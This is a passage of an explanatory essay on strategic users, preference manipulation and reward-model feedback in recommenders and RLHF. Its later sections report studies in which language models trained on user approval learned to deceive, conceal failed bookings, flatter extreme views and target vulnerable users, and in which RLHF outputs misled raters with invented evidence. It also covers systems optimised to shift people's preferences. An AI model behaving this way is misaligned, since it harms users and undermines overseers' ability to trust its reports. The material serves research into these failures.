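| The outcome itself, with the features following | Different | P(y) changes, P(x\|y) doesn't |

Content creators adapt both by gaming the system, as with a misleading thumbnail, and by improving the video itself, as with better editing. A developer who treats all adaptation as cheating will discard useful signals.

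Horowitz and Rosenfeld built a classifier that anticipates how people will change their features and how those changes will affect their outcomes. Here are its results on card-fraud data with simulated reactions. Welfare is the average benefit people get from the predictions made about them, minus what they spend on changing their features.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores reactions | 66.7% | 0.25 |
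| Retrained every round | 75.8% | −0.06 |
| Anticipates changed features | 78.4% | −0.16 |
| Anticipates changed features and outcomes | 87.8% | −0.65 |

Each gain in accuracy came with a loss of welfare. As with the video site, some of the accuracy came from changing people, and here the change left them worse off. Somerstep and colleagues found that, in a simple model of the labour market, employers who anticipate workers' reactions do better and end up with a more skilled workforce. In a more detailed simulation, however, anticipation reduces workers' total welfare, and inequality between groups can remain.

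### Users who train their own feeds

Unlike an applicant, who faces one decision, the user of a feed influences a long series of them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model this as a repeated game in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. A service commits to an algorithm and a set of user types, then uses each response to infer which type fits the user best. Knowing this, the user chooses a way of responding that gives the best recommendations in the long run.

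In the main example, a film service sorts users into three types: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. Consider a user who likes 80% of horror films and 50% of comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, the service assigns them to the third type and recommends equal amounts of each genre, so they like 65% of the recommendations. If the user ignores all comedies, the service recommends almost only horror, and they like about 80%.

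A user who knows that the service sorts people into crude types chooses the type that gives the best result. This also gets the service more clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic users never reduce a service's payoff under a fixed algorithm if both sides want the same thing, and extend this to some cases where interests only partly agree. But someone reading this user's record might now conclude that they never enjoy comedies.

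### Why data from one algorithm can mislead the design of the next

The false record starts to matter when the service changes its algorithm. Suppose it considers removing films flagged as toxic. The filter would remove most of the horror films our user likes, and they would like only 20% of the remaining ones. It would also remove most of the comedies they dislike, and they would like 90% of the remaining ones. Since the user has never clicked on a comedy, the service expects clicks to fall from 80% to 20% at best, and drops the plan. But the user would have switched to clicking only on comedies, and clicks would have risen to about 90%.

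Cen and colleagues prove that such mistakes are possible even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the service's user types are detailed enough to describe any behaviour. Under certain conditions, some users' preferences can make the error nearly as large as the range of possible payoffs. A small change in the algorithm can make a different strategy slightly better for the user, who then behaves completely differently. With naive users, by contrast, the error shrinks as the user types become more detailed.

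Importance weights can't fix this, because people's response to a film depends on the algorithm as well as the film. A trial of the new algorithm would help only if the participants noticed the change and had time to adjust. If they kept ignoring comedies out of habit, the trial would seem to confirm the wrong forecast.

Adding more detailed user types can also backfire. A new type might fit our user's pretence better than "only horror" does but lead to a worse feed. The user would then have to pretend harder or try something else, and the service could lose clicks.

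Some services look for signals that people don't know about, such as how long a post stays on the screen. Cen and colleagues argue that users eventually find out and adapt to those signals, so they suggest removing the reason to strategise. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and a naive user gets a payoff of at least κ. The second condition is needed because a feed of videos that everybody hates also gives users no reason to be strategic. One proposal is to let people choose between several algorithms. If our user could select a horror feed, they could click honestly on comedies elsewhere.

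### Users with minority tastes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60% deliberately curate their feeds. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting, and skipped those from the wrong ones.

In the researchers' model, a service briefly observes a new user and then settles on one kind of video to recommend. In one example, minority users like 90% of niche videos, 90% of mainstream ones, and none of the videos that the majority likes best. A minority user who watches the videos they like has a 19% chance of watching something mainstream but nothing niche, and the service then wrongly classifies them as a majority user. Skipping every mainstream video removes this risk. The user loses 0.30 units of enjoyment now but gains 0.35 later, so skipping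 is worthwhile.

A service that treats this viewing as honest will conclude that minority users dislike mainstream videos. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would be at least as well off if the others in the group watched honestly. The exaggeration gives the service a more extreme picture of the group, which makes it harder for each member to be recognised.

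The researchers also conclude that minority users would watch every niche video, including those they dislike. That doesn't follow from the recommendation rule in their example, which counts anyone who watches only niche videos, or nothing, as a minority user. It could follow if the service required positive evidence of niche tastes.

One proposed remedy is to promise users that mainstream videos won't affect later recommendations. Another is to rely more on explicit signals such as likes, because pressing a button doesn't force people to choose between watching what they enjoy now and getting better recommendations later. But in the music-player experiment, likes were the signal people changed most clearly.

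### Raters who disagree about what the system should do

Raters can also be strategic if they care how the finished system behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features and compares answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater makes these comparisons as if they had different weights. Here is one of the paper's examples, with names added for the features.

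| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Directness, warmth | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0 |
| Value to rater 1, who wants directness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to rater 2, who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reported total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 gets answer b instead of a by pretending to dislike warmth. This manipulates a method that maximises the raters' total value, and a similar example works against a method that maximises the value to the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite work showing that standard RLHF in effect combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that can reward misreporting.

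A single rater can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose ten raters each get a value of about 1 from answer a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Answer b also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as a certain style of heading. The eleventh rater pretends to care about headings with a strength of 10, the most that the method allows. This just outweighs the other ten combined, so the method picks b, and the true total value falls from about 10 to 0.01. (The paper defines welfare as an average but calculates this loss as a total. The proportion lost is the same.)

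Raters only pick one answer or the other, but they can exaggerate by being consistent. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose preference has a strength of 10 picks their favourite more than 99.99% of the time. The eleventh rater can imitate this by always choosing the answer with headings. A lower cap on strength would prevent this attack, but would also discount genuine strong preferences.

### The price of making honesty the best policy

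A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two outcomes. Strategyproof rules that involve chance can only pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

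To see how much value this can lose, suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Following one rater gives a total of about 1, while the compromise gives 9.9. But if a method picked the compromise, each rater would have a reason to pretend to dislike it.

The researchers avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best guaranteed value, given the uncertainty in the estimates. If five raters give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. If the last rater reported 100 instead of 3, the median would still be 1, but the average would rise from 0.6 to 20.

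The main assumption is that the policy can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them less direct. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of its median weight. In effect, raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature, and nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options. The two answers in the table above violate the independence assumption because the warmer one is less direct.

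The algorithm also requires rewards that are linear in known features and enough varied comparisons from every rater. The possible gain from lying is of the order of

κ √(d/n)

for d features and n comparisons per rater, where κ is large if the rater's comparisons leave some possible policies poorly covered. Halving this gain takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. The bound on the loss in value has two parts, one of the order of √(d/k) and one of the order of k√(d/n), leaving out coverage and logarithmic factors. To keep the second part constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each of them.

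The paper concludes that the algorithm approaches the policy with the highest average value as raters and comparisons increase. But the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their mean, which isn't true for skewed preferences. If 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the mean is +0.6 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would remove the warmth even though keeping it has a higher average value. A majority vote limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so sincere strong preferences get no extra weight either.

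Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. A system needs more protection when each person can influence it more. A rater who is one of thousands usually has little to gain from misreporting, while the user of a personal feed fully controls the feed's data.

### People who try to teach the system

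Strategic feedback can also make learning easier. Methods that infer goals from behaviour traditionally assume that people are "literal", meaning that they simply follow their preferences. Haupt and colleagues contrast this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person may be "pedagogic", choosing actions to teach the system what they want.

In a hypothetical music service, half the listeners like only jazz, the other half like both jazz and blues, and each presses "like" on one track. The first group always chooses jazz. In the second group, a literal listener is equally likely to choose either genre. A pedagogic listener realises that a like for jazz would be ambiguous, and chooses blues 90% of the time.

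After a person gives jazz a like, a predictor that assumes literal listeners gives a 1/(1 + 0.5) = 67% chance that the person likes only jazz, while one that assumes pedagogic listeners gives 1/(1 + 0.1) = 91%. Here is the average log loss for each combination (lower is better).

| | Predictor assumes literal | Predictor assumes pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners are literal | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Listeners are pedagogic | 0.26 | 0.17 |

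Teaching helps even if the predictor isn't designed to account for it. Treating literal people as teachers adds 0.17 to the loss, because the predictor infers too much from what they didn't choose. This is worse than treating teachers as literal, which adds 0.09 because the predictor is less confident than it could be. If a developer had to pick one assumption for everybody, the pedagogic one would be better only if more than about 65% of listeners were teaching. A predictor that allows for a mixture of both would avoid most of this problem if the developer could estimate the proportions.

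The film fan who ignored comedies was also teaching the service, but about which feed to provide rather than which films they liked. A model trained on the same clicks to predict enjoyment would have underestimated how much they liked comedies.

### Do people really choose their best response?

Most of these results assume that people know the algorithm and work out the best reaction to it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the first assumption and studies people who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples. If families don't know that books count, nobody buys any, and the school, with its cutoff of 150, wrongly rejects everyone with 100 to 150 books. Its accuracy is then 75%, the same as when everyone games and the school ignores it. If half of the families respond perfectly and half don't respond at all, accuracy is 87.5% at every cutoff from 100 to 150,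 so adjusting the cutoff doesn't help.

People's beliefs about algorithms are often guesses. Haupt and colleagues' respondents had their own theories about how TikTok connects videos and users, and one repeatedly clicked on a favourite topic without knowing whether it worked. In the ultimatum-game experiments, people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have paid more. Cen and colleagues assume that users understand the algorithm perfectly, and argue that imperfect knowledge would make the problems worse. They don't prove this claim, and it may not hold for people too unsure of the algorithm to bother with a strategy.

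*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) makes a weaker assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that people can't optimise against a complicated model and instead compare a few options, such as whether to retake a language test before applying to a college. Their method trains a classifier to predict which option a person will choose, given how the deployed policy would treat each one. It can learn from choices that are noisy or appear irrational, because it doesn't need a formula for what people want. Each deployment provides one example per person, rather than one measurement of the whole population. They tested the method only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The classifier would also need new data whenever people's beliefs about the algorithm changed.

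Noise can also make retraining more stable. When all the jazz listeners stopped pressing "like" at the same prediction, the predictions alternated forever. Suppose instead that half of the listeners stop at predictions spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the other half like 50% of jazz tracks whatever the service predicts. When the service predicts θ, the like rate is then 0.75 − 0.5θ. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0.75, 0.375, 0.56, 0.47 and so on, approaching 0.5.

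## What should be predicted when the system changes what people want?

Strategic listeners change how they press "like" but keep their tastes, so a predictor of enjoyment still has one correct answer. If a music service changes a listener's tastes, there may be two correct answers. For example, a listener might enjoy 60 of every 100 jazz tracks at first, and 90 after the service has made them fonder of jazz. One predictor can be right about the listener before the change and another right about the listener afterwards, but they lead to different conclusions about how much jazz the service should have played in the first place.

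*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A predictor could forecast both requests accurately, but that wouldn't settle which one the assistant should follow. The choice is even harder if Alice changed her mind because the assistant had soothed her worries, having learned in training that she is easier to satisfy when relaxed.

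### A decision problem with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of situations, actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the reward can change too:

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states". These include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from behaviour can't reliably separate them. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation s, with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves them in state θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ would rate that step. A person in any state can rate any step, including steps that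 happen while they are in a different state. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what a barman should serve them when they are drunk.

A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under the reward function of every state θ that the person could reach. The developer then has to choose a utility function over whole histories, which amounts to deciding which θ's reward function to use at each step. Treating θ as part of the environment's state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, but somebody still has to make that decision. Better data can't settle it, because the ambiguity remains even when all the reward functions are known, as the paper assumes.

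### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at +10 and conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If it stops, he goes back to his original views.

Real-time reward adds up the ratings Bob gives each step at the time it happens. Over H rounds, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories in every round gives −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

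| Rounds | Do nothing | Influence Bob every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more rounds, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objected at the start. This happens even though the predictor forecasts every rating correctly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it.

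Real-time reward can still favor influencing Bob even if he rates the idea below −100 to show how much he hates it. If he reported −1,000, influencing him would still give a higher total reward from the thirteenth round on. He could report an even lower rating for a longer horizon, but the later Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the ratings of different selves also assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which philosophers dispute.

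An alternative is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and stick to them. This protects him if he has his original views when the developer collects the data. If he is a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best policy under those preferences is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and point out that retraining may not undo it, because Bob will give the same ratings again. The predictor learned from his original views and the one learned from his conspiracy views are both performatively stable, in the sense used earlier. Each is also perfectly accurate about the preferences Bob has under the policy it leads to.

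Fixed preferences can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then come to dislike it and rate each further round at −10.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose ratings count. The table shows the best policy under each one for three examples, with Bob starting from his original views. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines please a reader at first but leave them disillusioned. Showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing in this example.

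| Objective | Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories | Poetry | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | Do nothing | News until the last round |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last round | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be without the system | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
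| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change to how their preferences evolve | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version that the developer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

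Final reward gives the system the most freedom to change what people want. Even with a single round, converting Bob earns 100 when judged by his new preferences, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

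EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total of θ's ratings and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all versions welcome, which a tutor might have. The constrained objective forbids even that. But the original Bob loses 110 points whenever the system shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so ParetoUD leaves only inaction.

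Only these two objectives avoid unwanted influence in all three examples, and they do it by matching what would happen without the system. That isn't always what people want. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and no nudge at −100. Bob's example has the same ratings and transitions, so a rule that uses only those must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone.

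This is the paper's strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on the list of eight being complete. A developer can't get around it by recording more facts, such as whether the change came through true information, because deciding which extra facts matter is itself a judgment about which influence is acceptable.

### Shorter planning horizons

Making a system plan less far ahead can reduce influence. A system trained over three steps can't learn an influence that takes five. Short horizons also leave less time for influence to raise total reward, as with Bob, who is worth converting only if at least three rounds remain. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second effect for deterministic problems in which the person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than anything available without it, the change is optimal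 under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the reader's disillusionment comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon may also make other tactics worthwhile, such as building a habit that keeps people watching. The paper constructs a problem in which influence is best exactly when the number of rounds is odd. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, so a developer has to test each kind separately.

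### Estimating how a recommender changes its users

A developer has to predict influence before penalising it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, predict it from ordinary logs of what a service displayed and what people chose. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item as a list x, and assume that the item's value to the user is u_tᵀx. They also assume that the probability that the user chooses an item is proportional to its share of the items displayed times exp(β u_tᵀx). A larger β means that people choose the items they value most more consistently.

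The method trains a transformer on past displays and choices. The model outputs a distribution over the user's next preferences, and the choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next choice. The logs contain the actual choice, so the developer can train the model without observing preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer simulates one display and one choice, adds them to the user's history, and repeats.

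The researchers then need to say which changes are a problem. They don't try to define bad changes. Instead they pick some "safe" ones and measure how far the recommender departs from them:

D = Σ_t E[x_tᵀ u_t(recommender) − x_tᵀ u_t(safe)]

One quantity to predict is how much more people value the chosen items with the preferences the recommender gave them than they would with safe preferences. The safe preferences can be either people's initial ones or the ones they would develop if a recommender showed them items at random, which is called the "natural" shift.

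Suppose a listener's value for a jazz track has risen from 1 to 3 while using the service, and would have risen to 1.5 if the service had played random music. Each jazz track then adds 2 to the distance from the initial preferences and 1.5 to the distance from the natural ones. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the values under the current, initial and natural preferences, which is 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 for jazz. A folk track worth 2 under all three would score 6, so the recommender would play folk, although the listener currently prefers jazz.

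The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of preference space, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences toward those regions. Here are the average total values over an interaction for policies trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender trained for | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
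|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but with items that had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. The penalties removed most of this effect. They also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that the paper calls slight but few companies would accept. The penalised policy's high sum is unsurprising, because training maximised that sum.

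It is more useful to test the method when the developer has only the logs. The researchers trained a penalised policy entirely inside the learned model and then tried it on the simulated users, where its sum was 15.52, close to the 16.05 above. The learned model also ranked the policies correctly, but it overestimated the sum for the more manipulative policy, which was trained the same way but without the penalty, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. A company that used such a model to decide whether its recommender was acceptable could be falsely reassured.

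Real users would be harder to model. The method infers preferences from choices, so if listeners skip songs they enjoy to stop the service from recommending more like them, it would wrongly report that their tastes had changed. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward influencing users' preferences. The simulation shows that the method can detect and reduce such influence, but not how much of it real recommenders cause.

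### Who chooses the baseline?

Neither baseline is neutral. Initial preferences are the ones a person had when the service began recording, which might have been at age fourteen or in the week after a divorce. Penalising every departure from them counts the ordinary changes of growing up as harm.

Random recommendations avoid this, but their effect still depends on what is in the catalogue. If most of a video site's catalogue is angry political commentary, people who watch random videos may become angrier, and the "natural" shift will include that anger. Carroll and colleagues (2022) would prefer to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random recommendations instead.

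The choice of what counts as doing nothing can decide the result. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing because they expect a feed based on upvotes to show it, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, the constrained objective would require the system to leave readers as disillusioned as clickbait would. The default is even less clear for a chatbot, where it could be a refusal or the answer the person would have found with a search engine or a rival chatbot.

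In practice the company that runs the system will usually choose the baseline, and it benefits from one that makes its own influence look normal. Publishing the baseline would at least let other people object to it. Another option is to ask users how they would like to change, since someone may want to learn to enjoy opera. The DR-MDP has no direct way to express this, a limitation Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because it assigns rewards to the system's actions and not to changes in a person's state of mind. A user's answer would also reflect what they want now, so it would have some of the drawbacks of initial reward.

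### Training on users' approval

The examples so far are hypothetical or use hand-built users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. These simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or a discussion of politics. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage harmful plans, conceal failed bookings, and agree with extreme opinions, because the simulated users rewarded this.

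At first every simulated user could be won over in this way. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the emotional-support conversations susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved badly only with them. Average figures would barely show this, because if a model misbehaved in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate would be only 1.8%. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

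The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the behaviour, even at three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

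These users' rules for giving feedback mostly stayed the same while the policy moved towards answers that the rules wrongly rewarded. The person changed only in the advice task, where a user who took the risky option enjoyed it in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. They also had no real users, so although the study shows what training does with exploitable feedback, it doesn't measure how common such feedback is. But the problem could arise at a company that trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, even if few of its users were exploitable.

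### Did RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF could still make their judgments worse. In the study, 35 people checked answers about long stories, with three minutes for each answer, and ten programmers checked code, with ten minutes for each program. The raters were paid more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

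| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward predictor | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, predictor trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the model's outputs were hardly more accurate. Raters spent about as long on them as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote.

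*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious flaws in the training behind these results. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward predictors received none of the story text. Neither the model nor the predictor had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

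Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general predictor, using a newer model that saw the full stories and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had fallen slightly in their replication of the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the predictor's score rose. They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests on people.

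Real people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but the later work undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. A better reading is that training produces persuasion when the reward predictor lacks the information that makes an answer right or wrong. That can also happen without a bug, when raters judge legal or medical advice they can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept this general risk.

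### Showing raters what happens next

Since people usually rate advice before they see its consequences, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing them simulated consequences first. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. If U is the value that a person eventually gets, the two kinds of feedback estimate

foresight: E[U] according to what the person believes after the conversation

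hindsight: E[U] according to a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but not the hindsight value, because the simulated outcome of a purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer who bought nothing got a value of 0, and one who bought something unsuitable got −1. For a suitable purchase, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 got 0.8.

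Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three has 8K. If the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does, the customer expects a value of 1 and gives a high rating. If the chatbot is honest, the customer leaves with nothing, so immediate ratings favor the lie. Once the customer sees that the television isn't 8K, the lie has a value of −1, compared with 0 for honesty.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly shows an 8K picture with probability q, the lie is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is less than honesty is worth as long as q is below one half. But if the simulator is usually wrong about one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

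Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 10,000 of them for training. Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the world. With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B's satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the true value to customers fell below zero, which means customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, ratings and value rose together and the value ended above zero, even when customers saw only part of the outcome. The researchers found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study with real participants, hindsight training also improved both the value people got and their satisfaction.

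The result is convincing for shopping, where a customer's needs stay the same and only their beliefs are wrong. The theory assumes that each person's preferences are fixed. Bob's preferences change, so hindsight wouldn't help him. If he were shown his future as a conspiracy theorist, he might be appalled, but the man he had become would rate it +100. If the later Bob gives the rating, hindsight feedback becomes final reward, the objective that gives a system the most freedom to change people. A developer who uses hindsight feedback therefore has to decide whether the person before or after the change rates the simulated outcome.

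### Should changed preferences count in full?

One reason to respect changed preferences is that the later person has to live with the result. Someone who has come to love jazz is poorly served by recommendations based on their old taste. New preferences may also be better informed, since people often can't know whether they like something until they have tried it. People may have good reasons for changing, as Alice may have had when she stopped dieting, and a developer that overrules what they want now substitutes its own view of which version of them is authentic.

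The case for discounting the later Bob's ratings is that a system shouldn't get credit for approval it manufactured. If those ratings count in full, almost any influence can be justified as long as it succeeds. It can also be easier to satisfy people by changing them than by serving them, so the system will tend to favour preferences that are easy to satisfy, whether or not they are good for the person. People's happiness with the result is weak evidence that the change was good for them, because the training selected for that happiness.

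These arguments conflict less if a developer separates predicting what to give people today from predicting how much to reward the policy in training. Suppose the jazz listener now enjoys 90% of jazz tracks, up from 60%, while similar listeners randomly assigned to hear random music enjoy 70%. The service could use the 90% figure to choose tonight's music, but reward its long-term policy as though the figure were 70%. The listener would get music they like, and the policy would earn no extra reward for having changed their taste.

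Serving current preferences would still entrench them, because playing jazz to jazz lovers tends to keep them jazz lovers. It would also deny Diana's trainer credit for the change she is glad of. An exception for changes people asked for in advance would cover her if she had signed up for nudges while energised, but not if she had never thought about it.

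## Does collecting new feedback keep a language model's reward predictor accurate?

Most experiments on this question study a policy that adapts to its reward predictor, with another model simulating the human raters. As training changes the policy's answers, the old labels cover fewer of them, and researchers test whether new labels fix this. The simulated raters apply the same standard in every round, so these experiments don't include the effects of people tiring, changing their minds or trying to steer the system. The prompts usually come from a fixed dataset.

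Some of the results should still apply to people. When users start making unfamiliar requests, new labels should help a predictor just as they do when a policy starts writing unfamiliar answers. The results about old labels apply less well, because keeping every label is safe in these experiments only if the labels stay correct. A simulated rater's labels do, but labels from people may go out of date.

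### Asking for feedback during training

Christiano and colleagues' system normally asked people to compare clips throughout training. When the team instead collected every comparison at the start, the system performed poorly. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, because the predictor had learned only part of the goal. An untrained agent loses nearly every rally, so the early clips probably contained many missed balls and few winning shots.

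The online version refitted its predictor on old and new comparisons together. For video games such as Pong, it kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight. It also trained several predictors on random samples of the data and asked people about the pairs of clips on which these predictors disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

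Updating the predictor during training changes the reward the policy learns from, so the team used learning algorithms that can handle such changes. For the simulated robots, the team also adjusted the bonus for trying varied actions, because an agent that explores too little may not respond when the reward changes.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining reward predictors for language models over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The researchers then trained a new predictor on these choices and a new policy on the predictor's scores. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main predictors had 70 million, one hundredth as many as the gold model.

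They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting model by the KL divergence, which is the average over the policy's own answers of

log [π(a|s) / π_start(a|s)]

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once this distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept positive gold scores even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

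The researchers also varied what each round took from the earlier ones.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round, all rounds, or a sample from all rounds | All rounds did best, especially at distances of 50–200 |
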